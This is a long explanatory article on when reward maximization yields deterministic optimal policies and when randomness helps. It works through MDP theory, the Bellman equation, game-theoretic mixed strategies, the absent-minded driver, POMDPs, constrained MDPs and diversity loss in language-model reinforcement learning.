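# Why reward maximization favors deterministic policies and when games require mixed strategies

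## Policies, rewards and mixed strategies

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from a numerical reward instead of from examples of the right answer. The agent tries actions and receives a reward for each attempt, and training makes the actions with high rewards more likely. Engineers have used these methods to build strong players of Go, chess and StarCraft, and now apply them to language models that have already learned to imitate text.

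Training an agent to maximize reward often narrows its behaviour, so that an agent that used to do several different things in the same situation comes to do only one. This is harmless in problems where one good action is enough. But an opponent can beat a player whose next move is predictable, and a language model that gives the same wrong answer ten times has wasted nine attempts. To work out whether reward maximization makes this narrowing unavoidable or whether it results from particular objectives and training methods, we need some vocabulary from the theory of single-agent decisions and from game theory.

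### One agent, fixed rules

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic policy chooses its action at random in at least one situation. The standard model for comparing policies is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which one agent acts step by step in an environment whose state it can see and whose rules do not change. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, regardless of how the agent got there.

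The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) give an example with a start state, a good state and a bad state. At the start, the agent chooses between two actions. Action 1 leads to the good state with probability p and otherwise to the bad one, and action 2 swaps these probabilities. The good state gives a reward of 1, and the other two give 0. From the good or the bad state, the agent returns to the start whatever it does, and the cycle repeats forever.

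Since the rewards never stop, the usual practice is to discount them: a reward t steps ahead counts for γ^t of its face value, where γ is a number below 1. The average of the discounted total, over all the luck in the environment and in the policy, is the expected return, or expected reward for short. Suppose the agent picks action 1 with probability x. Its chance of reaching the good state on each round is then

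q = xp + (1 − x)(1 − p),

and its expected return from the start is γq / (1 − γ²).

When p = 0.8 and γ = 0.9, always choosing action 1 earns 3.79, tossing a fair coin between the actions earns 2.37, and always choosing action 2 earns 0.95. The agent earns less as it moves probability from action 1 to action 2. If p = 0.5 instead, the two actions are equally good, and the agent earns 2.37 whatever x is.

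### Two players

In that example, p stays fixed whatever the agent does, but an opponent's behaviour may change in response to the agent's. The textbook case is matching pennies, in which two players, Even and Odd, each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal them together. If the coins match, Even wins Odd's penny; if they differ, Odd wins Even's. Each cell below lists Even's payoff and then Odd's.

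| | Odd shows heads | Odd shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Even shows heads** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **Even shows tails** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

The two payoffs in every cell add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and the game is called zero-sum. A pure strategy is a complete, deterministic plan for playing a game. Here that is just "heads" or "tails", but in chess it would have to include a reply to every position that could arise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. A player with a mixed strategy randomly picks one whole plan before play begins, while a player with a stochastic policy randomly picks an action in each situation. With a single move per player, the two are equivalent.

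A best response is the strategy that earns the most against a given opponent strategy. If Odd shows heads 80% of the time and never adjusts, Even's best response is to always show heads, which earns an average of 0.6 pennies a round. Against an opponent who never adapts, Even faces a one-agent problem and has no reason to randomize.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing alone. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because one player always gains by switching. If both show heads, Odd does better by switching to tails, and then Even does better by switching too. Odd then goes back to heads, Even follows, and the cycle repeats. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and pure strategies has at least one equilibrium once mixed strategies are allowed, so the equilibrium in matching pennies must involve randomness.

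### Measuring the spread

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. It is the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, with the sign flipped. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33, and a two-headed coin has 0. People who train language models monitor entropy for signs that the model's distribution is narrowing. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps and the agent stopped exploring.

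The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is the average, under the first distribution, of the logarithm of the ratio of the first distribution's probability to the second's. With the nine-in-ten coin first and the fair coin second, the divergence is 0.37, and in the opposite order it is 0.51. Order can matter much more, since the divergence is 0.69 with the two-headed coin first and the fair coin second but infinite in the opposite order, because the two-headed coin gives zero probability to tails, which the fair coin produces half the time.

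Trainers use this measure to penalize a policy when its probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually the model from which reward training starts. A coefficient called beta sets the weight of this KL penalty.

### Copying first, then playing to win

AlphaGo, the Go program from the AI laboratory DeepMind, is a clear example of a program that learned varied play by copying experts and then lost that variety when it was rewarded only for winning. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, first trained a network on 30 million positions from an online Go server to predict the human expert's move, which it did correctly 57% of the time on games it had not seen. A network trained to predict people has to reproduce their disagreements, so where experts split between two moves, the best prediction gives some probability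 to both. They then trained the same network further on games against its own earlier versions, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, regardless of whether its moves were varied or resembled human play.

The network retrained with rewards won more than 80% of its games against the network trained to copy human moves. But the weaker network worked better inside the full AlphaGo program, which also searches ahead through possible continuations. Silver and colleagues guessed that this was because humans select "a diverse beam of promising moves", while reward training optimizes for the single best one.

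DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its later program for the video game StarCraft II, to keep its play varied. StarCraft players cannot see the whole map, and its strategies can beat one another in a cycle, so a predictable player is easier to beat there than in Go. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that imitating human replays gave the agent a diverse set of strategies. During the reward training that followed, they penalized the agent whenever its action probabilities differed from those of the imitation policy, so that it would keep trying the many ways people play. Even with this penalty, the agent became much stronger, with the imitation policy alone ranking above 84% of human players and the final agents above 99.8%.

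Board games provide similar evidence. Imitation predicts human moves well but may fall short of expert strength, while learning from self-play produces strong play that people may find hard to understand. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) addresses this problem in chess and Go by using a KL term to keep a search close to an imitation policy. The resulting policy was stronger than imitation alone and predicted human moves better.

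Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, measured how far training on game results narrows a chess network's policy without a KL penalty. The network picks its moves without searching ahead, but it had first been trained to imitate a search program and had inherited that program's spread of moves. From the opening position there are 197,281 possible sequences of four moves, two by each side. The starting network needed about 22,000 of them to cover 95% of its probability. After about 2,000 steps of training on game results alone, a single sequence carried 99.9% of the probability. Runs with a KL penalty toward the starting network kept about 640 sequences when the policy came first in the divergence, the usual order in language-model training, and about 1,600 when the reference came first.

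The collapse did not clearly make the network stronger. In a tournament where each network played its top-rated move, the collapsed network scored level with the starting network, and the two penalized ones finished about 10 and 17 Elo points higher, with margins of error of about 8 points. The ranking changed when the networks drew their moves at random from their own probabilities. The most concentrated networks then did best, because a spread-out policy sometimes draws a bad move. Concentration therefore has some value in chess, but these results don't show that a program must play a single opening to win.

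### Three claims that sound alike

A quick explanation of the chess result would be that reward maximization favors deterministic policies, so of course the variety went. That sentence can mean at least three things:

- some optimal policy is deterministic;
- every optimal policy is deterministic;
- training ends in a deterministic policy.

The answer depends on whether every optimal policy is deterministic or only at least one is. If every optimal policy were deterministic, a policy could stay varied only by giving up reward, so maximizing reward would require diversity loss (a fall in the variety of good outputs a policy produces, which many papers call mode collapse). If only at least one is guaranteed to be deterministic, a varied policy may earn just as much reward, and any diversity loss must then have another cause, most likely the training method.

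Grand-Clément proves that every MDP with finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards has a deterministic policy that is optimal even among policies that can randomize and use the full history. The theorem assumes that the environment does not adapt to the agent's policy. In matching pennies, an Even player who always shows heads loses every round once Odd notices, while one who shows heads 60% of the time loses an average of only 0.2 pennies a round to Odd's best reply.

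An optimal policy need not be deterministic. By the same theorem, a policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state if and only if it gives positive probability only to the best actions in each state. If two actions tie for best, the policy can divide the probability between them in any way. In the three-state example with p = 0.5, the two actions tie in every state, so every policy is optimal. With p = 0.8, an optimal agent must choose action 1 at the start, but it can still randomize in the good and bad states, where both actions have the same effect.

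Exact ties are common in language-model training because many models are trained with a verifiable reward, an automatic check that usually gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a problem has fifty correct solutions, all fifty tie. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) states mathematically that training on such a reward optimizes the total probability of a correct answer but does not constrain how that probability is divided among the correct answers. A model that alternates between two valid proofs therefore gets the same reward as one that always writes the same proof.

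Whether training ends in a deterministic policy depends on the training procedure, and there is stronger evidence that training narrows the policy. In *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2023) analysed the simplest setting, a bandit, which is a choice among several actions with only one state. The policy is a softmax, a formula that turns scores into probabilities, and after each try the algorithm adjusts the scores in the direction that raises expected reward. When no two actions have the same average reward, the probability of the best action goes to 1.

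When two actions tie for the highest reward, training can still favor one of them. For example, three actions might pay 1, 1 and 0 and have current probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average update to an action's score depends on how often the policy already picks that action, so with a step size of 1 the first action's score rises by 0.10 and the second's by only 0.06. After one step the probabilities are about 0.53, 0.31 and 0.16. Both good actions have gained, but the gap between them has grown. Mei and colleagues argue that this continues until the first has almost all the probability, which makes the policy nearly deterministic even though every split between the two good actions earns the same reward. Their argument covers the average update, leaves out the noise of individual samples, and requires the two good actions to start with unequal probabilities.

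Several recent papers on language models treat one of these claims as if it implied another. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) correctly states in a lemma that a deterministic distribution reaches the maximum. Its proof adds that every optimal distribution is deterministic, which holds only when a single option is best. The paper then concludes that optimizing without regularization "inevitably leads to deterministic policies", but this is a claim about training, which the lemma cannot support. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) calls a proposition "Mode Collapse", but the proof shows that any distribution over correct answers reaches the same optimum. The single-answer result appears only after the proof restricts attention to the corners of the set of distributions, which are by definition the policies that always give one answer.

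*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the strongest claim, calling collapse a "structural property" of the expected-return objective. But its theorem assumes a softmax policy that follows the gradient of that objective, much the same setting as the bandit above. A policy that splits evenly between two equally rewarded outcomes and gives no probability to worse ones also maximizes expected return. The theorem describes how the policy changes under one kind of training, and a different procedure could optimize the same objective in another way.

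## Checking whether a deterministic policy is enough

Suppose a light comes on red in 70% of trials and green in the other 30%, in random order, and a player scores a point for each correct guess. If the player guesses red with probability x, the expected score per trial is

0.7x + 0.3(1 − x) = 0.3 + 0.4x.

A player who always guesses red scores an average of 0.70 points per trial. A player who guesses red 70% of the time, to match how often the light is red, correctly guesses red in 49% of trials (0.7²) and green in 9% (0.3²), for an average of 0.58. Each guess of green lowers the expected score by 0.4 points because it has a 30% chance of being right, compared with 70% for red.

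The score is a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.3, and the player chooses the weights. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest number, so putting all the weight on red gives the highest possible score. The general result for a single agent extends this argument to problems with many steps.

People still often match the probabilities. In *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022) paid adults for correct guesses in a task where one of two shapes was right 70% of the time. In the last 60 of 240 trials, only 5 of 20 participants always or nearly always chose the better shape, as did 13 of 39 in a second run with twice as many trials. With three shapes, right 70%, 15% and 15% of the time, 12 of 20 participants in the shorter run settled on the best one. Baboons working for food settled on the best shape in both versions.

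Saldana and colleagues think people match because they are looking for a pattern in the sequence, which is harder with three shapes. Looking makes sense if there might be a pattern, because recent outcomes would then help predict the next one. If the sequence is truly random, looking for a pattern only loses them points.

### From one guess to many steps

In a longer problem, an action also affects which state comes next, so the agent can't judge it by its immediate reward alone. Let v(s) be the highest expected return available from state s. The value of an action is then its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, averaged over the possible next states s′:

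Q(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)].

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a takes the agent from s to s′, and r(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step. An agent that randomizes in state s and acts optimally afterwards earns a weighted average of the Q values in that state. As in the guessing game, it can do no better than the largest of them, so in every state

v(s) = max Q(s, a), where the maximum is over the actions a.

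This is the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman.

Take the three-state example from the previous section, with p = 0.8 and γ = 0.9. The start is worth 3.79, the good state 4.41 and the bad state 3.41. At the start, the two actions are worth

- action 1: 0.9 × (0.8 × 4.41 + 0.2 × 3.41) = 3.79
- action 2: 0.9 × (0.2 × 4.41 + 0.8 × 3.41) = 3.25

An agent that tosses a coin on its first move and plays optimally from then on gets the average of the two actions' values, 3.52. One that tosses a coin on every visit gets only 2.37, because it makes the mistake repeatedly.

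So far the argument assumes that we know the values v(s), but they depend on the optimal policy we are trying to find. Grand-Clément resolves this circularity in two steps.

The first step is to show that the Bellman equation has exactly one solution. We can start with any guess at the values, put it into the right-hand side, and use the result as the next guess. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the guesses that follow them differ by at most γd, because future values are weighted by γ. Since γ is less than 1, repeating the calculation shrinks the difference towards zero, so all starting guesses converge to the same solution. In the example, if every value starts at zero, the estimates for the start state after each of the first four rounds are 0, 0.72, 0.72 and 1.30. After 100 rounds, the estimate is within about 0.0001 of the true value.

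The second part of the proof is to show that no policy can beat this solution, even one that randomizes and remembers everything that has happened. Suppose the agent follows its own policy for one step and then stops, collecting v(s′) for the state it has reached. By the averaging argument, its expected total is at most v(s). If it takes two steps before stopping, the same argument applies to the second step and then to the first, so the bound is still v(s). After n steps, the final v(s′) has weight γⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. In the limit, only the agent's own rewards remain, and they can't exceed v(s) on average.

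A deterministic policy reaches this limit by picking an action with the largest Q value in each state. If several actions tie, it can pick any one of them. Its average Q value in each state is then the maximum, so its expected return from state s is v(s).

### The theorem and where it comes from

These steps prove the theorem from the previous section, that some deterministic policy is optimal when there are finitely many states and actions and the return is discounted. Grand-Clément's lecture notes (November 2026) give a stronger version, in which a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal from every starting state, and its values are the only solution of the Bellman equation. The theorem assumes a visible state and fixed rules, as in any MDP, and an agent that maximizes a single expected return.

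Bellman (1954), in *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, pointed out that a decision maker does not need to list every sequence of decisions in advance, only a rule that gives the next decision for each state. His "principle of optimality" is that, in an optimal policy, whatever the first decision was, the remaining decisions must be optimal for the state it led to. Where chance affects the outcome, he measured a policy by its expected return.

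In *A Markovian Decision Process* (1957), Bellman applied this to a factory deciding when to inspect and repair a machine. He assumed that any state could lead to any other in one step, and showed that the best total over N steps grows in proportion to N, at the same rate from every starting state. He concluded that a single steady-state policy is optimal in the long run.

Later authors cite different sources for the existence of a deterministic optimal policy. Milani Fard and Pineau (2014), in *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, attribute it to Bellman's work of 1957, while Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, refer readers to Ronald Howard's 1960 book. Grand-Clément credits F. d'Epenoux with rewriting the discounted problem in 1960 as a linear program (maximizing a linear function under linear constraints),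 which leads to a second proof.

### The same result from geometry

The second proof describes a policy by its state-action frequencies, which are how often it visits each pair of state and action, with later visits discounted. Write μ(s, a) for the frequency of taking action a in state s. A visit at step t adds γᵗ to the total, so

μ(s, a) = Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in s and choosing a at step t), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

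The expected return is the sum over all state-action pairs of each pair's frequency times its expected reward, so it is linear in the frequencies. It is usually not linear in the policy's action probabilities, because when an agent randomizes in two states in a row, the chance of a particular sequence of actions depends on the product of their probabilities.

In the three-state example, the agent is at the start on steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the start has a total frequency of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26. If the agent chooses action 1 there with probability x, the two actions have frequencies of 5.26x and 5.26(1 − x). The good state has a frequency of 4.74q, where q is the chance of reaching it on each round. Only that state gives a reward, which is 1, so the expected return is also 4.74q. If the agent always chooses action 1, q is 0.8 and the return is 3.79, as before.

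The agent can't choose the frequencies freely, because it has to enter a state before it can act there. For each state s′ they must satisfy

Σ μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) μ(s, a),

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′. The left-hand sum runs over the actions in s′ and gives the discounted time the agent spends there. The right-hand side is the discounted time that flows in. Any non-negative numbers that satisfy these equations are the frequencies of some policy. To recover its action probabilities, divide each frequency by the total for its state. (In a state with a total of zero, any action will do.)

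These constraints are all linear, so the possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, like a cube but usually in many more dimensions. Every point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners. Because the return is linear, the return at any point is the same weighted average of the returns at the corners, so it can't exceed the return at the best corner. This is the same argument as in the guessing game, with policies in place of guesses.

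We still need to show that the corners are the deterministic policies. We can ignore states the agent never reaches. Each remaining state has one equation, and by a standard result in linear programming, a corner has no more positive entries than there are equations. Each remaining state also needs at least one positive entry, since the agent must do something there. So at a corner, each of these states has exactly one positive entry, and the policy always takes the same action there.

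*Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives a short proof that every deterministic policy is also a corner. Suppose the policy's frequencies were an average of two other sets of frequencies. Frequencies can't be negative, so both other sets would have to be zero wherever the policy's own frequency is zero. They would then involve the same actions as the policy in every state it visits, which makes all three sets identical. To show the converse, that every corner is deterministic, the paper relies on the fact that a deterministic optimal policy always exists. Using that fact here would be circular, so the argument above counts entries instead.

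In the three-state example, the agent has two actions in each state, which makes eight deterministic policies. With p = 0.8, these policies are the corners of a lopsided cube. The four that choose action 1 at the start are the corners of one face, and every policy on that face earns 3.79 because the choice of action in the other two states makes no difference. With p = 0.5, every policy in the cube earns 2.37.

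Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, prove a version of this geometry without discounting, for agents that minimize their average cost per step. Their proof assumes that, under any fixed policy, the agent ends up in the same group of states wherever it starts. They also show that the policies at two neighbouring corners differ in only one state, so a policy on the edge between them needs to randomize only in that state.

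### Optimal policies when actions tie

As the previous section explained, a policy is optimal from every starting state exactly when it uses only best actions, however it divides the probability among them. An ordinary single-objective MDP can therefore have stochastic optimal policies, but it always has a deterministic one too. Roijers and colleagues correctly state that some optimal policy is deterministic, but a few pages later they mistakenly write that a stochastic optimal policy "cannot occur" in such an MDP.

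Bellman had already noted in 1954 that the best return is unique but that more than one policy may achieve it. One of his examples has two gold mines and one digging machine. A successful dig extracts a fixed share of the gold in that mine, while a failed one extracts nothing and destroys the machine. The best policy is to dig in the mine with the higher ratio of expected gold from the next dig to the chance of losing the machine. When the ratios are equal, Bellman says to "choose either".

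For example, suppose a successful dig takes half the gold in a mine. The first mine holds 100 ounces, and the machine survives a dig there 80% of the time. The second holds 400 ounces, and the machine survives half the time. Both ratios are 200. The owner can expect 150 ounces in total whichever mine comes first, so they can toss a coin to decide.

Mixing two optimal policies takes more care if they are optimal only from one particular starting state. Grand-Clément gives an example in which the agent moves from the start to either a left or a right state, and from there to a good state, which pays 1 on every later step, or a bad state, which pays nothing. The agent stays in whichever of the two it reaches. There are two actions:

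| | Action 1 leads to | Action 2 leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Start | left | right |
| Left | good | bad |
| Right | bad | good |

An agent that always takes action 1 goes left and reaches the good state, and one that always takes action 2 goes right and reaches it too. With γ = 0.9, both earn 8.1, the maximum possible. An agent that tosses a coin between the two actions in every state ends up in the bad state half the time and earns only 4.05 on average. Each deterministic policy would make a bad choice in a state it never visits, but the coin-tossing agent can reach that state and make the bad choice there.

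The agent can mix these policies safely by tossing a coin once, before the first move, and following the chosen policy throughout. This averages their frequencies, so it also averages their returns. Tossing a coin in every state produces different frequencies, but it is still safe if both policies are optimal from every starting state, because then both policies and any mixture of them use only the best actions in each state.

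Near-ties are common when rewards are measured quantities, though exact ties may be rare. Milani Fard and Pineau wanted medical advice software to offer doctors several good treatments instead of only one. Their policies give a set of acceptable actions for each state, without probabilities, and let the user choose. They judge each set by the return the user would get by always choosing its worst action. In their test on a web navigation task, people who received such hints did better than people alone or the computer alone.

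If all the actions an agent uses are nearly tied, each with a Q value within ε of the best in its state, the agent loses at most ε at each step, or ε / (1 − γ) in total after discounting. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the total loss is at most 0.1.

### A checklist

If the answer to all five questions below is yes, some deterministic policy is optimal. If any answer is no, a deterministic policy may still be optimal, but this is not guaranteed.

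1. Are there finitely many states and actions? The theorem also covers a continuous range of actions, such as a steering angle between two limits, if the range includes its end points and the rewards and transition probabilities vary smoothly with the action. Without some such condition there may be no best action at all, as when action n pays 1 − 1/n and the list of actions never ends.

2. Does the agent see everything that affects what happens next? If recent events matter, they have to be part of the state. If there is a deadline, so does the time remaining. An agent that can't tell two different situations apart may gain by randomizing.

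3. Do the rules stay the same whatever policy the agent adopts? They can involve chance, as the coloured light does, and they can include other players whose behaviour is fixed. An opponent who can learn the agent's policy and respond to it breaks this condition.

4. Is the total reward discounted, or does the problem end after a set number of steps? An average over an endless run also works under conditions like those of Luo and Pappas.

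5. Is the goal a single expected total of rewards, with no side constraints? Milosevic and Scherf (2025), in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning*, class diversity and exploration among the goals that can make the objective a nonlinear function of the frequencies, and its maximum may then lie away from the corners. The same can happen when a nonlinear formula combines several objectives into one score.

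## Spotting single-agent problems that need randomness

An agent with no opponent may still need a stochastic policy if it can't tell apart two situations that it meets in one episode, has to keep an average within a limit, or is scored on several attempts together. The randomness is often an inferior substitute for memory or coordination, so an agent that can remember or coordinate its choices may not need it.

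### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver sitting in a bar, planning his trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he drives past both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

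A deterministic plan has to prescribe the same action at both exits. Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Suppose instead that the driver continues with probability p and makes a fresh random choice at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even flipping a fair coin earns 1.25, more than the best deterministic plan.

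The driver has to choose at random again at the second exit. If he tossed a coin once, in the bar, and followed the same plan at both exits, he would earn either 0 or 1, an average of 0.5. To get home he has to act differently at two exits that look identical to him, and he can only do that by chance.

Piccione and Rubinstein prove a general version of this, which they credit to Isbell (1957). Randomizing can beat every deterministic plan only if the same observation can come up more than once in a single run. If each observation comes up at most once, the expected payoff is linear in the action probabilities at any one observation when the rest of the plan is fixed. The agent can then move all the probability there to the best action without lowering the payoff, and repeat this for each observation in turn. If an observation recurs, the payoff can contain terms like p², where p is the probability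 of an action there, and the best p may lie between 0 and 1.

So hidden state does not make randomness useful in a single choice. A doctor who can't tell which of two treatments a patient needs, and can give only one, should always give the one that works more often, like the player guessing the coloured light. The same is true across a thousand such patients if each one is a separate case.

Hidden state gives an agent a reason to randomize only if the agent can meet the same observation more than once in an episode, in situations that call for different actions, without remembering the earlier encounters.

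The driver's problem has also led to a dispute about rational planning. Under the best plan he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three, so at any exit he should believe with probability 0.6 that it is the first. If he now recalculates the best p, he gets 1/3 instead of 2/3, and Piccione and Rubinstein see a paradox in this change. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry reply that there is no inconsistency, because the recalculation assumes that a new choice at this exit also changes the choice at the other one. If the driver can change only the present choice, continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and exiting is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. The dispute doesn't affect the best plan to make in the bar.

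### How much randomness hidden state can require

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP with hidden state. A memoryless policy for a POMDP chooses its action from the current observation alone. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) show in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* how badly such a policy can do if it is also deterministic.

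Their example has two states that look the same and two actions. In each state, one action pays R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action costs R and leaves the agent where it is. The winning action in one state is the losing action in the other. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the possible returns are:

| Policy | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Always the same action | −8 at best |
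| A fair coin at every step | 0 |
| The two actions in turn | 8 at worst |
| The winning action every time, which requires seeing the state | 10 |

An agent that repeats one action wins at most once and then loses forever. An agent that alternates between the two actions loses at most once, at the start, because each win takes it to the state where the other action wins. But it has to remember its last action. Raising R widens the gaps between these policies without limit.

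Singh and colleagues prove that a POMDP, unlike an MDP, may have no memoryless policy that is best for every observation at once. The best mix of actions can also depend on where the agent starts. In the two-state example, choosing by a fair coin flip is best if both starting states are equally likely. If the agent always starts in the same state, it should choose that state's winning action about 53% of the time.

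Montúfar, Ghazi-Zahedi and Ay (2015), in *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control*, put a limit on how much randomness a memoryless policy needs. A deterministic policy gives positive probability to one action per observation. They prove that some optimal memoryless policy has at most

U × (A − 1)

additional positive probabilities, where U is the number of observations that more than one state can produce and A is the number of actions. In the two-state example, U is 1 and A is 2, so the limit is one additional action, which is what the coin uses.

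Some problems require a memoryless policy to be as random as possible. Suppose ten states look the same to the agent, and each has a different right action out of ten. The right action gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to a random state, while a wrong action gives a reward of −1 and leaves the agent where it is. The best memoryless policy gives all ten actions equal probability and takes ten tries on average to find the right one. An agent that remembers which actions have failed takes 5.5 tries on average.

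In many problems the limit is more than enough. Montúfar and colleagues tested a maze with four actions and two ambiguous observations, where the limit is six additional probabilities. Two cells produce one of these observations, and an agent that always makes the same move there loops forever without reaching the reward. It should choose randomly between east and west. The team trained policy models with 2 to 30 adjustable parameters, and the one with 23 did best. The two smaller models could not represent a good policy, and the two larger ones learned more slowly.

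Müller and Montúfar (2021), in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*, explain where the need for randomness comes from. When only the action probabilities at one observation vary, the expected return is a ratio of two polynomials whose degree is at most the number of states that produce that observation. If only one state does, both polynomials are linear. The return then only rises, only falls or stays constant as probability moves from one action to another, so some deterministic choice is best. If two states produce the observation, the polynomials can contain squared terms, as they do for the driver.

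Hidden state can also make a safe action better than randomizing. Montúfar and colleagues describe two states that look the same to the agent, where the best action in each brings a large penalty in the other. A third action brings a moderate penalty in both but leads to a state where every action earns a high reward. An agent that can't tell the two states apart may do best to take this third action, which it wouldn't need if it could see its state.

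### Unfamiliar problems as hidden state

An agent that sees the full state during training can still face hidden state afterwards. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (2021) argues that an agent trained on a limited set of situations doesn't know exactly which problem it will meet in a test. Which problem it faces then acts as a hidden part of the state, even if each problem on its own is an ordinary MDP. The paper calls this an "epistemic POMDP" because the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

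Rahme (2022), in *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms*, describes an agent that has to name the animal in a picture in as few guesses as possible. A deterministic policy that mislabels a new picture repeats the same wrong label forever, while even completely random guessing eventually finds the right one.

Suppose the agent gives three labels probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being right, keeps guessing until it is right, and can't remember its earlier guesses. If it always guesses the first label, it never finishes in 40% of cases. Guessing uniformly at random takes three guesses on average, and so does guessing each label with a probability equal to its chance of being right. The best mix makes each label's probability proportional to the square root of that chance, which gives about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19 and takes 2.7 guesses on average. An agent that remembers its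 guesses can try the labels in order of likelihood, which takes 1.5 guesses on average.

Rahme concludes that adding uniform randomness everywhere is a mistake, because the amount should reflect how uncertain the agent is. An agent that is sure of the label should give it. These averages all assume that the agent weights possible problems by likelihood. Planning for the worst possible problem is closer to facing an opponent.

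### Adding memory

The driver could tie a knot in his handkerchief as he passes the first exit. He would then reach the first exit without a knot and the second with one, so he would face each situation at most once per trip, and a deterministic plan would get him home for a payoff of 4. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out such devices to study the effect of forgetting, but an agent's designer can often add one.

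Fox (2016), in *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, shows that we can treat any policy with memory as a memoryless policy for a larger problem. The contents of the memory become part of the state, reading it part of the observation, and writing to it part of the action. An agent that remembers its whole history never faces the same history twice in an episode, so by Isbell's result it doesn't need to randomize in a problem of finite length.

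A little memory may be enough. Fox mentions a program that played Atari games well using only the last four screen images. But planning with unlimited memory is hard. Müller and Montúfar note that when the number of steps is fixed, finding the best such policy is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of storage. If the problem never ends, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case. Finding the best memoryless policy is also hard in general, but memoryless policies are much simpler to store and run.

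### Limits on averages

Suppose drug A cures 80% of patients and causes side effects in 30%, while drug B cures 60% and causes side effects in 10%. A hospital wants to cure as many patients as possible while keeping the average rate of side effects at or below 20%. Giving everyone drug A breaks the limit, and giving everyone drug B cures only 60%. If the hospital tosses a fair coin to choose each patient's drug, it cures 70% on average and causes side effects in 20%, which is within the limit.

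Such a limit adds one linear condition on the state-action frequencies. It cuts through the polytope from the previous section and can create new corners on the edges between deterministic policies. Each limit adds one equation, so a corner can have one more positive entry, which lets the agent mix two actions in one state. An optimal policy therefore needs at most as many randomized choices as there are limits, a result in Altman's 1999 book on constrained MDPs.

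The test is whether the limit applies to an average over chance or to every run. A delivery robot with a fixed battery charge can't use more than its charge on one trip and make up for it on the next, so its limit applies to every run. Adding the remaining charge to the state makes the problem an ordinary MDP with a deterministic optimal policy.

Replacing the limit with a fixed penalty doesn't solve the hospital's problem, because no penalty makes the 50–50 mix the only best policy. If the penalty for each case of side effects equals the reward for a cure, both drugs score 0.5 and every mix of them is optimal. With a smaller penalty, the best policy is to always give drug A, and with a larger one, it is to always give drug B.

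*Constrained Markov Decision Processes for Response-Adaptive Procedures in Clinical Trials* (Baas, Braaksma and Boucherie, 2024) applies the theory to a trial that compares a new treatment with an existing one. Patients arrive one at a time, and each treatment either succeeds or fails. The state is the number of patients and the number of successes so far for each treatment. The aim is to maximize the expected number of successes within the trial.

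Without further conditions, some deterministic rule is optimal, but it may give most patients the same treatment and leave too little data to compare the treatments. Baas and colleagues therefore require the trial to have a low probability of reporting a difference when none exists and a high probability of detecting a real one. The first probability is calculated assuming that the treatments are equally good, while the calculation of the second allows them to differ, so Baas and colleagues reweight the two to make both linear in the same frequencies. The theorem then applies.

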